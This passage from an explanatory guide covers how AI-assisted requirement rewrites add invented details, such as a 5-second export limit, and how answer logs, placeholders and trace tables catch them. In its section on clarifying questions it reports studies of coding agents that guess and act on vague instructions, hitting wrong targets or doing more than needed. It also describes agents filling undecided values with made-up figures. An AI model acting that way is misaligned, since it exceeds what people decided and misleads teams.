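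A low rating means that a system had no real safeguard. It doesn't measure how often the system invented details. The survey quotes a rate of 19.5%, but that comes from a benchmark of general ChatGPT answers, not test generation. The ratings are also based on judgment, and the studies they cover date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

Hallucination in this survey means a mismatch between a test and its requirement, so the criterion doesn't cover details invented in the requirement itself. A system with perfect control of hallucination would still turn an invented "within 5 seconds" into a test. Traceability, another of the six criteria, matters more for such details because the team has to find every test that depends on the limit once Dana has answered. Five of the eight studies rated low on traceability, and the two that rated high required people to write requirements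 in a restricted language or a fixed template.

### Spec-driven development in practice

In the export project, a different person could have handled each step, and any of them might have asked about the limit. Spec-driven development, in which a written specification guides an AI agent that plans, codes and tests, removes some of these chances to ask. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how people use it. They interviewed 21 practitioners, of whom eight had built and released a tool for it and 13 used such tools or their own workflows. They also analyzed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant to the practice, and 266 active and popular public code repositories.

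Agents drafted the specifications for nearly all the interviewees, who supplied the intent and reviewed the result. A person could notice an invented limit during that review, but only three of the 13 tool users read the specifications in full. Six read them partly or skimmed them, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organizations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together.

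Ten of the 21 interviewees approved a specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision. The specification was their main point of human control, but only three of the ten read it in full. Three others read it partly, three delegated the review to agents, and the study doesn't classify the tenth.

Nearly all the interviewees then verified the code mainly with tests that agents had written. "None of those tests are written by hand," one said. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can enter all three. This inference is plausible given how people described their work, but the study didn't count how often it happens. Some interviewees insisted that an agent must not review its own implementation. A separate reviewer may well catch coding mistakes, but it would still treat "within 5 seconds"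 in the specification as a requirement.

An invented detail may look better supported than it is when the same document contains the design that depends on it. The researchers used a language model to classify a sample of 1,000 specification documents from the repositories and estimated that 77.6% described how to build the software as well as what it should do. A reader who sees the 5-second limit next to a detailed plan for hourly file preparation could easily assume that somebody had discussed both.

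The repositories contain few signs that a second person was involved. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person had changed a specification. Bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines of specifications, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments.

Agarwal and colleagues caution that these traces don't show how closely people read specifications or whether they review them elsewhere. For example, a team could discuss every line in a meeting and leave no record in the repository. The 98.3% is also less striking than it looks, because 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit (a saved change), and a file saved once normally has one author. A single tool, OpenSpec, produced 78.4% of the files in the sample, and private company projects may work differently.

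Spec-driven development can also help people spot invented details, because they can read the specification before any code exists. Most interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, although they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Some read an agent's draft and realized what they had not yet decided. One tool maker asks of each draft, "is that what I want?"

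The researchers recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. For the export function, this would show the 5-second limit to someone who could question it. A logging clause elsewhere in a long document could still go unnoticed.

Agents can also depart from a specification while implementing it. In the researchers' example, the specification says that a session expires after 30 minutes and the agent implements 60. Automatic checks can detect the mismatch but can't determine which figure is right. If an agent had built the plain 40-second export, a check would have reported a fault in the code, even though that code would have been closer to what the finance team needed.

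### Which additions to check first

No study found so far measures the full path from an invented requirement to its cost. The evidence covers separate steps, with different models and kinds of error, so multiplying the rates would not give a meaningful estimate. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) restates the common software engineering view that early defects are costly to fix and often carry over into the code. That view concerns defects in general, including omissions and ambiguity.

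A team therefore has to judge which additions could do the most damage. Krentsel and colleagues advise giving more human attention to changes that have serious consequences, rest on uncertain assumptions or are hard to reverse, while routine changes can be left to automatic checks. The order below applies this idea to additions in a rewrite, but it is a practical judgment that no study has tested.

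| Order | Kind of addition | Example from the export function | What could follow if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affects safety, privacy or a contract | "shall log each export" | The company collects records of which employee exported what and when, without having decided to |
| 2 | Is costly to reverse | "within 5 seconds" | The team has to remove the hourly job, the storage and the access rules |
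| 3 | Feeds many later artifacts | "for up to 10,000 rows" | The team has to correct the design, the test data and the user guide |
| 4 | Is local and easy to change | "as CSV" | Developers change the file format in one place |

Safety, privacy and contracts come first because mistakes there can harm people outside the project, and correcting the code later may not undo the harm. An addition that fits several rows belongs in the highest one. The last row's priority depends on the project, since a file format becomes hard to change once other systems read the files automatically.

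The ranking can change as the design develops. At the time of the rewrite, the 5-second limit seems to be a matter of cost. Once the designer decides to store prepared files, copies of financial reports sit in a new location that somebody has to protect, so the limit moves up to the first row. The additions are therefore worth ranking before design starts and again when the main design decisions are known.

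If a rewrite contains a few additions, an analyst can ask about all of them. The ranking is more useful when an agent has rewritten two hundred requirements and Dana has half an hour to answer questions.

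## Asking stakeholders first and leaving unanswered points open

The best time to use Dana's half hour is before the rewrite exists. Once "within 5 seconds" is on the page, people tend to discuss that figure instead of how long an export may take. An analyst can work in this order:

1. Find the gaps, meaning points where the original requirement permits noticeably different software.
2. Look for answers in documents the stakeholders have accepted and in the existing system.
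3. Choose which of the remaining gaps to ask about.
4. Ask the people who can decide.
5. Record each question and answer in a numbered log.
6. Have the model rewrite the requirement from the original, the log and the accepted documents alone. Wherever they give no answer, the model inserts a placeholder, a visible mark showing what is undecided and who must decide it.

The checklist of seven kinds of detail helps the analyst find gaps as well as additions. The export requirement, for instance, gives no report size, file format or reason. The analyst can investigate some gaps without asking a stakeholder, for example by counting the rows in last month's reports, although that count only describes current reports and doesn't establish what the limit should be. The analyst can rank the remaining questions by possible damage, as with additions, so a gap that affects privacy comes before one that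 affects a file name.

### Whether models ask without being told to

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a capable model can handle the asking by itself, using 69 kinds of routine operations task, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and agent software ran every version, with no human approving individual actions.

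The agents asked a clarifying question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. Some instructions were clear enough to need no question, so the ideal rate is well below 100%. The results of acting are more worrying. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted ended with the right action and nothing more. With the vaguest targets, the share was 8.6%. Across the five combinations, agents hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. (The paper's abstract calls these shares of all runs, but its detailed results fit only the narrower reading.)

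Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but vaguer intentions had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 30.2% of runs when the intention was clearest, 63.1% at the third of four levels and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent a definite question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a very vague intention does not. The possible damage made little difference, with the same agent asking in 42.0% of low-risk runs and 47.1% of high-risk ones.

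Deleting branches is a different task from rewriting requirements, and newer or larger models may ask more. Still, the results are a reason not to let the model decide which gaps are serious enough to raise. The software around the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask. A prompt for requirements work should therefore request a list of questions before any rewrite.

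### How two systems find gaps and form questions

In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates plain-language requirements into Signal Temporal Logic, a formal notation for how physical systems behave over time. The notation can't express vague words like "soon", so someone has to supply the missing numbers first.

The system handles vagueness and ambiguity separately. A vague requirement lacks a detail, such as how far a signal should fall. An ambiguous one has at least two readings. For example, the period in "within the next 30 seconds" could start now or when a signal first crosses a threshold.

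The detector, a small language model, finds vague requirements and labels what is missing: a time, a number or a logical condition. The researchers trained it on complete requirements and on copies in which GPT-4o had removed or blurred a detail, such as by changing "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high". GPT-4o then receives the requirement and the label and writes a question about only the missing detail. In the paper's example, a signal "will decrease", and the system prompts the user for the size of the decrease. The user replies 0.5, a model adds that figure to the requirement, and the detector checks the new version. If the reply doesn't supply the missing detail, the system prompts the user to restate what they mean.

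To detect ambiguity, a model translates the requirement into the notation several times and translates the results back into English. Where these versions differ, the original probably has more than one reading, so the system asks about that point. ClarifyGPT, a 2023 forerunner, similarly compared several programs written for the same request.

| Accuracy on the researchers' test set | Specialized detector | Best general model | Computer science students |
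|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 91.1% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Ambiguity | 93.1% | 54.9% | 72.0% |

The detectors had an advantage because GPT-4o had produced the flawed requirements for training and testing in the same way. Even so, the table suggests that a general prompt such as "tell me what's unclear" will miss a lot. It also produces worse questions. Annotators judged 92.6% of the system's vagueness questions correct, against 63.8% when GPT-4o worked from an ordinary prompt with examples. With the better questions, requirements took 3.7 rounds of clarification on average, compared with 6.5 when the researchers replaced the component that writes vagueness questions with an ordinary prompt.

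On two standard benchmarks, the resulting formulas matched 67.1% and 70.7% of the reference symbols, compared with 52.8% and 57.2% for the best earlier method. Much of this gain presumably comes from the answers, which the earlier method did not receive.

Annotators checked whether rewrites of 50 ambiguous requirements kept the original content, changed only the part the user had clarified and added no constraint the user hadn't confirmed. When the prompts included guardrails, 99.2% of GPT-4o's rewrites met all three conditions, compared with 98.1% without them. Neither percentage can come from a single yes-or-no count of 50 cases, so the exact figures need some caution, but all five models scored above 95%. Models apparently add very little when they have just received an answer and have to change only one phrase.

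ClarifySTL has no equivalent of Dana, however. Its users were ten graduate students and researchers whose job was to supply answers. It repeats its questions until its detectors find nothing missing, so someone who replies "I'd have to check with Dana" would get another request for a number. After a few rounds, they might make one up, and the requirement would contain an invented detail with a human source.

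*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) addresses a different gap, pragmatic ambiguity, which arises when readers understand the same words differently because they have different background knowledge. A system administrator may take "real-time" to mean updates every minute, while a business manager may be happy with hourly or daily ones.

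The framework uses a model to list the ambiguous terms in a requirement and write a question about each. It then searches the specification for answers, and if it finds them all, nobody needs to ask the stakeholders. Otherwise, it searches three collections of Wikipedia pages, from narrow to broad, which stand in for the knowledge of a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. If the passages it finds in the three collections differ too much, it flags the requirement as ambiguous.

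The researchers tested the framework on two transportation specifications with 288 requirements, 76 of which experts had labelled as ambiguous. The best of four models, GPT-4o-mini, reached an average recall of 0.75 (recall is the share of cases in a category that a detector finds). A broad set of Wikipedia pages is a rough substitute for an expert, and the results come from only the 40% of requirements that the researchers had held back for testing. But the search of the specification is worth copying, because it can keep stakeholders from being asked questions they have already answered in writing.

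The framework's rewriting step can add unverified detail when nobody answers the model's questions. For a road-traffic system that had to calculate "measures of effectiveness", the model generated a sensible question about which metrics the team meant and how it would define them. A model rewrote the requirement without an answer, using the specification and the broadest Wikipedia collection. The new version required daylight measurements, with thresholds in lux. Another rewrite turned "shall archive cached data" into a rule to keep the data for at least a week. The prompt had explicitly forbidden new functionality and changes of scope.

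Evaluators still gave GPT-4o-mini's rewrites average scores between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 3 for relevance, clarity and consistency, so the daylight example isn't typical. Nair and Anish say that an analyst must validate every rewrite, but the analyst would do better to ask a stakeholder first.

### Questions that don't plant an answer

Suppose the analyst reaches Dana and asks, "Is 5 seconds acceptable?" Dana will probably say yes, and would probably say yes to 1 second too. The answer would confirm that 5 seconds is fast enough, but not that 6 seconds, or even 6 minutes, is too slow, as a 5-second limit implies. The log would still show a stakeholder's "yes" beside the number, so the limit would look as if it came from finance.

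"What happens if an export takes a minute?" needs a different kind of reply. Dana might say that people would start the next report in the meantime, or that the bank needs the file by six o'clock. From either reply, the analyst would learn something about the work that a limit should protect. This question also contains a number, which could make Dana think in minutes, so the analyst might then ask about an hour or overnight.

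| Gap | Question that suggests an answer | More open question |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Is 5 seconds acceptable? | What happens if an export takes a minute? |
| File format | Is CSV all right? | What do people do with the file once they have opened it? |
| Report size | Is 10,000 rows enough? | Which reports do you expect to grow, and why? |
| Reason | Is this for the auditors? | Who uses the exported figures? |
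| Logging | Should we log each export for security? | Has anyone ever needed to find out who exported a report? |

Logging is the hardest subject to raise neutrally, because even an open question may suggest a feature that nobody had considered. If no policy requires a log and no stakeholder has mentioned a problem, the analyst may reasonably leave logging out of the requirement without asking.

Examples inside a question can steer people too. One of the model questions in Nair and Anish's prompt is "How frequently should the reports be generated (e.g., daily, weekly)?" The examples show what kind of answer is wanted, but they could lead someone to pick "daily" when the real need is "whenever an account closes". Neither this study nor ClarifySTL compared leading questions with open ones, so the advice rests mainly on reasoning. Nair and Anish acknowledge a related risk in their own work.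 The experts who labelled the requirements had seen interpretations written by GPT-4, which may have pulled their judgment towards what they had just read.

### The answer log and what counts as an answer

An answer log needs six fields. The example names the stakeholder who answered the original three questions (Lee) because a later reader has to know whom to contact.

| No. | Question | Exact words | Speaker | Date | Can this person decide? |
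|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who needs to export reports? | "Only the finance team, at month end." | Lee | March 2 | Yes |
| 2 | What format do the files need? | "Whatever opens in Excel." | Lee | March 2 | Yes |
| 3 | How quickly must an export finish? | "It mustn't hold people up. I'd have to check with Dana." | Lee | March 2 | No, Dana decides |
| 4 | What happens if an export takes a minute? | No answer yet | Dana | Sent March 3 | Yes |

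The exact words matter because summarizing Answer 3 as "exports must be fast" would lose the reference to Dana. The question matters because a "yes" means little without it. The last field depends on the subject as well as the person. For example, Lee can say who exports reports but can't set the speed. Unanswered questions also belong in the log because they show which gaps someone has noticed and whose replies the team is waiting for.

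Some replies need interpretation because many tools offer a recommended option, which makes it easy for a model's guess to become a stakeholder's answer. *speckit clarify* is a copy of a command from Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source toolkit for spec-driven development. For short-answer questions, it tells the model to suggest an answer and to use that suggestion if the user replies "yes". GitHub's *Community Presets* lists an add-on that puts a recommended option on every clarifying question.

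If a stakeholder with the authority to decide accepts an option the model suggested, that is a real answer and the detail is confirmed. The log should include all the options as the stakeholder saw them, with the model's suggestion marked. If it contains only "5 seconds, Dana, March 3", a later reader will assume that Dana proposed the figure.

Accepting all the suggested answers at once is weaker evidence of what a stakeholder wants than answering each question, because the person may not have read every item. Trail of Bits' *ask questions if underspecified*, a set of instructions for AI agents from a security company, recommends letting users reply "defaults" to accept all the suggested choices. This is sensible for trivial points, but the analyst should ask again separately about anything costly or sensitive. The same instructions suggest an option worded "Not sure - use default", which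 fills in a value even though the stakeholder doesn't know the answer. The log should record that reply as "not sure" and mark the default as the model's choice.

A stakeholder who answers "whatever is normal" delegates the choice, if they have the authority to, but leaves the value open. An analyst can ask what they have in mind as a comparison, since "normal" may mean the current system, which takes ten minutes, or a website they use at home. If the stakeholder really doesn't mind, the log should name the person who will choose. That person's choice then narrows the answer, as choosing CSV narrows "whatever opens in Excel".

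"I don't know" is a useful reply, but it doesn't supply the missing detail, so the analyst asks who would know and leaves a placeholder in the requirement. The analyst does the same when a stakeholder doesn't reply. An unanswered email saying "we'll assume 5 seconds unless we hear from you" is not evidence that the stakeholder agreed to 5 seconds.

### Marking every gap or filling some with defaults

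After sending its questions to stakeholders, a team can handle the remaining gaps in two main ways. It can mark every gap, or it can let the model fill minor gaps with defaults and list those defaults as assumptions.

Spec Kit, which has more than 96,000 GitHub stars, appears to follow the second policy. Copies of its specification command in other repositories tell the model to make informed guesses from context and industry standards and record them in an assumptions section. The marker [NEEDS CLARIFICATION] is reserved for choices that significantly affect scope or users, have several reasonable readings or lack a sensible default. The model may use at most three markers, so if it finds more such gaps, it marks the three most critical and guesses the rest. Context7's *spec kit*, a third-party summary, also gives a limit of three. Copies can be out of date, so a team should check the command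 file in its own installation against GitHub's repository before relying on these rules.

The rules in these copies could easily produce the invented limit for the export function. They tell the model not to ask about performance targets, because standard expectations for web and mobile apps will do. They also call for measurable success criteria, including figures such as times, so the model has to write a number without asking for one.

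A later command, `/speckit.clarify`, may catch the problem. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* recommends running it before planning, to ask about anything underspecified and add the answers to the specification. According to documentation on Mintlify, the command asks at most five questions per session and can ask about performance targets that affect the choice of technology. SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, a copy that names the official template as its source, has the same limit. But the guide also describes a shorter path for smaller features that omits this command, and an export button looks like a small feature. On that path, the person reviewing the draft has to notice the guess. In the words of GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." Many of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed didn't read their specifications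 in full.

Limits on questions protect people from fatigue. If two hundred requirements each took ClarifySTL's average of 3.7 rounds, someone would have to answer 740 questions, and Dana's half hour would allow less than three seconds for each. People who get too many requests may also stop thinking about them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts may well have been harmless, but a reviewer who has approved many in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

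| | Mark every gap | Fill minor gaps with defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on stakeholders | High, if every marker leads to a question | Low |
| Main risk | People stop reading the markers | People mistake a guess for a decision |
| Who decides what is minor | The analyst, when choosing questions | The model, while writing |
| Example | "within [time limit: Dana to decide]" | "within 5 seconds", with a note under "Assumptions" |

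The strongest objection to defaults is that they rely on the model to classify which gaps are minor. Whether 5 seconds is a minor detail depends on how the current system works and what happens at month end, and the model may have no information about either.

The two policies conflict less if the team decides separately which gaps to mark and which to ask about. In the copies of Spec Kit's command, each marker becomes a question to the user, so a limit on questions also limits how many gaps are visible. A team can instead mark every gap and ask only about the important ones. If work can't continue until a low-risk gap has a value, the team can put a labeled default in the requirement, such as "as CSV [default, not confirmed]". Readers can then see that the value is a guess without consulting a separate list. No study has compared these arrangements, but a label takes very little effort to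 add and is easy to remove.

Practitioners seem to favor marking gaps in specifications. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (October 2026), Claudino, Xing and colleagues examined 114 open-source repositories whose specifications guide AI agents. They derived 40 practices from the best examples, including marking and tracking unresolved decisions. Of 15 practitioners they interviewed, nine strongly agreed with using markers and 11 endorsed tracking unresolved items. One said that without stated expectations, the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

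The researchers also gave each repository a quality score from 0 to 30. The median share of commits that were bug fixes was 11.8% in the top third and 20.4% in the bottom third. This is an association, and it concerns the overall score, not the use of markers. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors and the bottom third 3, so larger and better organized teams may account for both the good specifications and the lower share of fixes. The researchers identified bug fixes from words such as "fix:" at the start of commit messages, so the figures also depend on how each team writes its messages.

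Even a clear causal effect on bug fixes would be weak evidence about invented requirements. For example, if the export team removed the hourly job because nobody needed it, the commit might not count as a bug fix.

One of the paper's examples shows how an invented limit could earn a good score. Claudino and colleagues illustrate measurable bounds with a requirement that users receive results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices". They recommend such bounds for settled decisions, but a reader can't tell from the sentence whether anyone had settled this one.

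### Rewriting from the log

With the log complete, apart from its open questions, the model can begin the rewrite. A short instruction is enough:

> Rewrite the requirement using only the original text, the answer log and the accepted documents supplied. Do not add any actor, number, format, condition, reason or feature that these sources do not support. Keep "should" and "shall" as in the original. Where a value is undecided, write [OPEN: what is undecided; who decides; log number] and do not suggest a value. Treat "I don't know" and missing replies as undecided. Put each capability in its own sentence and give the log numbers that support it. List any other gaps as questions after the rewrite.

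The instruction gives the model an acceptable way to leave a value out, and its last sentence gives it somewhere to put a new question. Asking for log numbers also makes each element easier to trace to its source. But the daylight measurements show that a model can add details even when told not to, so someone still has to check the result.

For the export function, the rewrite could read:

> 1. Only the finance team should be able to export reports at month end. (Answer 1)
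> 2. Exported reports should open in Excel. (Answer 2)
> 3. An export should finish within [OPEN: time limit; Dana decides; Question 4].
>
> New question for Lee: What should happen if someone in finance needs a report in the middle of the month?

This version omits CSV, the row limit and logging. It also omits "authenticated", since the designer can choose how the system recognizes the finance team. The new question is needed because "at month end" may mean that people usually export reports then, or that the system should refuse exports at any other time. The wording "monthly reports" in the fluent version hid this ambiguity.

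The third requirement will rightly fail any check for measurable wording, because nobody can test it yet. Someone may fill in a number just to pass the check. Some copies of Spec Kit's command include a checklist item that no clarification markers remain. This is a reasonable condition for finishing a specification, but it can also tempt people to guess. A due date for Dana's reply and a named person to follow it up make guessing less likely.

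Meanwhile, the team can build the first two requirements and measure how long a simple export takes, but it shouldn't build anything whose only purpose is to make exports faster. If an AI agent is doing the work, the team should explicitly instruct it to stop and ask when a task depends on an open value. Otherwise the agent may replace the placeholder with a value it made up.

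## Splitting a rewrite into elements and tracing each to a source

The fluent version of the export requirement is good practice for checking a rewrite against its sources, because it contains more problems than the version built from the log:

> The system shall allow authenticated finance staff to export monthly reports as CSV within 5 seconds for up to 10,000 rows, and shall log each export.

Most readers would form a single judgment of this sentence, and it would probably be too generous, because some of the details are right and the wording is confident. A safer method is to take the sentence apart and look for a source for each piece:

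1. Split the rewrite into elements. Eight slots help to find them: actor, action, object, condition, quantity, format, obligation and reason. A slot can hold several elements or none.
2. For each element, find the closest passage in the original requirement, the answer log or an accepted document.
3. Copy that passage exactly and note where it comes from.
4. Compare the element with the copied words and assign a status: supported, narrowed, unsupported or conflicting.
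5. Read the whole rewrite again and check that the sources support the elements in combination.
6. Read the sources from beginning to end and note anything that the rewrite dropped.

The first four steps produce a trace table. It helps to copy the passage into the table before choosing a status, because an analyst working from memory may treat a vague answer as support. An analyst who remembers that Lee "said something about speed" might mark a time limit as supported, but that is harder to do with the words "I'd have to check with Dana" in the table.

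Comparing the old and new wording, which a word processor can do automatically, is quicker but only shows what changed. It would mark "finance", "CSV" and "5 seconds" as new text, although Lee asked for "finance" and nobody asked for "5 seconds". It would also miss errors in wording kept from the original. If the rewrite had kept "staff", the comparison would show no change there, even though Answer 1 limits exports to the finance team.

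### The export rewrite in nine elements

| No. | Element | Slot | Closest passage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finance staff | Actor | "Only the finance team" (Answer 1) | Supported |
| 2 | export of reports | Action and object | "export reports" (original) | Supported |
| 3 | shall | Obligation | "should be able to" (original) | Narrowed |
| 4 | monthly | Object | "at month end" (Answer 1) | Narrowed |
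| 5 | CSV | Format | "Whatever opens in Excel" (Answer 2) | Narrowed |
| 6 | authenticated | Actor | "Only the finance team" (Answer 1) | Unsupported |
| 7 | within 5 seconds | Quantity | "I'd have to check with Dana" (Answer 3) | Unsupported |
| 8 | for up to 10,000 rows | Condition | None | Unsupported |
| 9 | log each export | Action | None | Unsupported |

The reason slot can stay empty because the rewrite gives no reason. The second "shall" has no row of its own because it depends entirely on the logging clause.

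The rewrite narrows "at month end" to "monthly." "At month end" describes when people export reports, while "monthly" describes which reports they export. The two overlap, but a quarterly report exported on March 31 fits only "at month end."

"Authenticated" is the hardest element to classify. Answer 1 implies that the system must keep other teams out. A login is the usual way to do that, but it isn't strictly required, because the IT department could instead install the export function only on the finance team's computers. The table lists the element as unsupported because no source covers how the system should recognize people. A reviewer could reasonably classify it as "narrowed" instead, and the question for the stakeholder would be the same.

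The word "None" in the table is a claim about all the sources, so the reviewer can't write it after checking only the most likely answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a similar rule in a system for checking claims about recorded runs of AI agents. A claim that something is absent can carry a marker showing where to look, but the marker doesn't count as proof.

The last step, checking each source answer for anything the rewrite lost or changed, finds two problems that are not in the table. First, the rewrite omits "only". It allows finance staff to export reports but doesn't exclude anyone else, so a system that also let the sales team export them would comply. Second, Lee left the speed for Dana to decide, but the rewrite makes it look as if somebody had already decided it.

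Some omissions are correct. The original allowed all staff to export reports, and the rewrite drops this because Answer 1 replaced it. The analyst should record the reason, or a later reviewer may put "staff" back.

### Tracing to origins and splitting into facts

The method combines two older ideas, the first of which comes from requirements engineering. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) divides a requirement's life at the moment it enters the specification. Tracing after that point connects the requirement to design, code and tests, while tracing before it connects the requirement to the statements it came from. In the export project, a link from the load test to "within 5 seconds" is an example of the first kind. The second kind would link "within 5 seconds" to something Dana said, but no such link exists.

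The researchers spent a year gathering evidence from more than 100 practitioners through focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation, and they reviewed more than 100 tools. The tools mainly supported the later period, but most of the problems that practitioners attributed to poor tracing came from missing or inadequate records of the earlier period.

Gotel and Finkelstein also explain why those records were often missing. Organizations treated them as optional, and the people who had to keep them often gained little from doing so. Interest in a requirement's origins faded once someone had signed off the specification. An answer log reduces the work, since an analyst has to note the replies anyway, but motivation is still a problem because the analyst has to fill in the trace table, while the person who benefits most is the designer who finds that an export takes 40 seconds.

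The table is just as useful for requirements that people write. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) points out that analysts also sometimes add requirements from their own knowledge that they can't trace to an interview.

The second idea comes from research on checking facts in generated text. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average. 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a reviewer who had to accept or reject whole sentences would have been partly wrong about each of those.

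Annotators judged whether Wikipedia supported a fact, not whether the fact was true. This suits requirements well, because the aim is to find out whether the stakeholders' answers support a detail. Two annotators labeling the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which model wrote the text.

Agreement would probably be lower for requirements. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain specific, objective information, and their method assumes that information in the source doesn't conflict. Stakeholder answers are often vague, and they conflict with the requirement they are meant to clarify, as with "staff" and "only the finance team".

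Later researchers have examined the splitting step. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a model-based method that flags sentences with several plausible readings when the context doesn't settle which one is meant. A tool with this ability might have flagged "at month end". The source text supported 99% of the claims Claimify extracted. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from longer answers. They found one factual error and 13 claims that readers couldn't understand without the surrounding text.

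Models therefore seem good enough to draft the first column of a trace table. The 13 unclear claims suggest that the person checking each element should also have the full statement it came from. For example, "within 5 seconds" is ambiguous without the rest of "an export finishes within 5 seconds".

### How finely to split

Suppose a hurried reviewer splits the export rewrite into three parts: who may export, what they can do and what the system records. The second part reads "export monthly reports as CSV within 5 seconds for up to 10,000 rows". The reviewer finds "export reports" in the original, "at month end" in Answer 1 and "Whatever opens in Excel" in Answer 2. Because most of the part has a source, the reviewer marks all of it as supported, including the invented 5 seconds.

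Models make this mistake too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a recurring error was to treat a complex statement as one unit and mark it as supported on partial evidence.

Splitting too finely causes other problems. "Up to", "10,000" and "rows" state a limit only when kept together, and small words are easily lost. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), generic splitting in the style of FActScore often divides claims too far and weakens words that express certainty or obligation. In a requirement, this could erase the difference between "should" and "shall", or drop "only". *TriQua* (2026), which checks each component of a statement and its qualifiers, can locate errors more precisely but can also be too strict.

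A practical rule is to split two parts if they could get different statuses, and to keep them together if they would share the same status and the same passage. "Export" and "reports" can stay together because the original has both in one phrase. "Within 5 seconds" and "for up to 10,000 rows" need separate entries because Dana could accept the time but reject the size limit. Words such as "only", "unless" and "up to" stay with whatever they restrict.

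The eight slots help find elements, but not every slot needs to be filled. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested a similar set of slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) for checking claims against evidence. The table gives the accuracy of two fairly small models on FEVER, a collection of mostly short claims.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 88.2% | 88.7% |
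| Fixed slots | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| Free splitting into facts | 87.2% | 93.3% |
| Fixed slots, then a check of the full claim | 84.5% | 78.7% |

The fixed slots lowered Gemma2-9B's score by 27.6 percentage points, while free splitting raised it slightly. On another dataset, the fixed slots helped the same model. A human reviewer is also less likely than a small model to lose the context of the full sentence while checking one of its parts. Even so, the results are a good reason to include step 5.

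The main danger, which Dey and Collomosse describe, is that every slot can have supporting text while the claim as a whole has none. Suppose the log contained another answer from Lee, about a different function: "Managers get their summary within a minute." A rewrite might then require finance staff to receive exports within a minute. "Finance", "export" and "within a minute" all have sources, but nobody set that limit for exports. Someone would notice the error only by rereading the full sentence next to the full answers.

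Exact quotations help for the same reason. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved results when each part had its own matching evidence, but could have no effect or make results worse when the evidence was coarse. The next reader can check a row more easily if it quotes the four words of Answer 2 than if it cites only "the interview with Lee", which is coarse evidence.

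### Details derived from several answers

Some details are well supported even though no single answer contains them. Suppose Dana finally replies to Question 4: "The figures are final at five, and the bank needs all the files by six." Lee then adds, as Answer 5, that there are 12 reports. A rewrite could state that the 12 exports must finish within an hour of the figures becoming final. Nobody mentioned an hour, but the statement follows from the two answers.

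The 5-minute limit counts as narrowed because it is only one of several ways to meet Dana's deadline. Dividing 60 minutes by 12 reports gives 5 minutes per export, but that limit is right only if the exports run one after another and nothing else takes up time. If the system can run them all at once, each one could take most of the hour.

| Derived detail | Quoted facts | Calculation | Extra assumption | Status |
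|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 exports finish within an hour | "final at five", "by six" (Answer 4); 12 reports (Answer 5) | 6:00 − 5:00 = 1 hour | None | Supported |
| Each export finishes within 5 minutes | The same | 60 ÷ 12 = 5 minutes | Exports run one at a time, without gaps | Narrowed |

The assumptions column matters most, because a correct calculation can make an invented premise look credible. If no source supports one of the assumptions, the result isn't supported either.

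*TRACER* (2026), a system for AI agents that use tools, has comparable rules. Each sentence in an answer needs source text that matches the tool's output exactly, character by character. The agent labels how the sentence relates to that text, for example as a quotation, a compression or an inference. An inference must quote the key facts behind it, such as the years or numbers in a calculation. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* also lets one claim cite several passages. Its checker accepts paraphrases but requires support for added facts, causal explanations and generalizations. The rule on generalizations would catch a rewrite that turned "the bank needs all the files by six" into a rule for every file the company exports.

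### The supported share

The table also yields a simple measure, the supported share:

supported share = supported elements ÷ all elements

For the export rewrite, this is 2 ÷ 9, or about 22%. Min and colleagues calculated the same kind of fraction for each biography and averaged the results. In their tests, a 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

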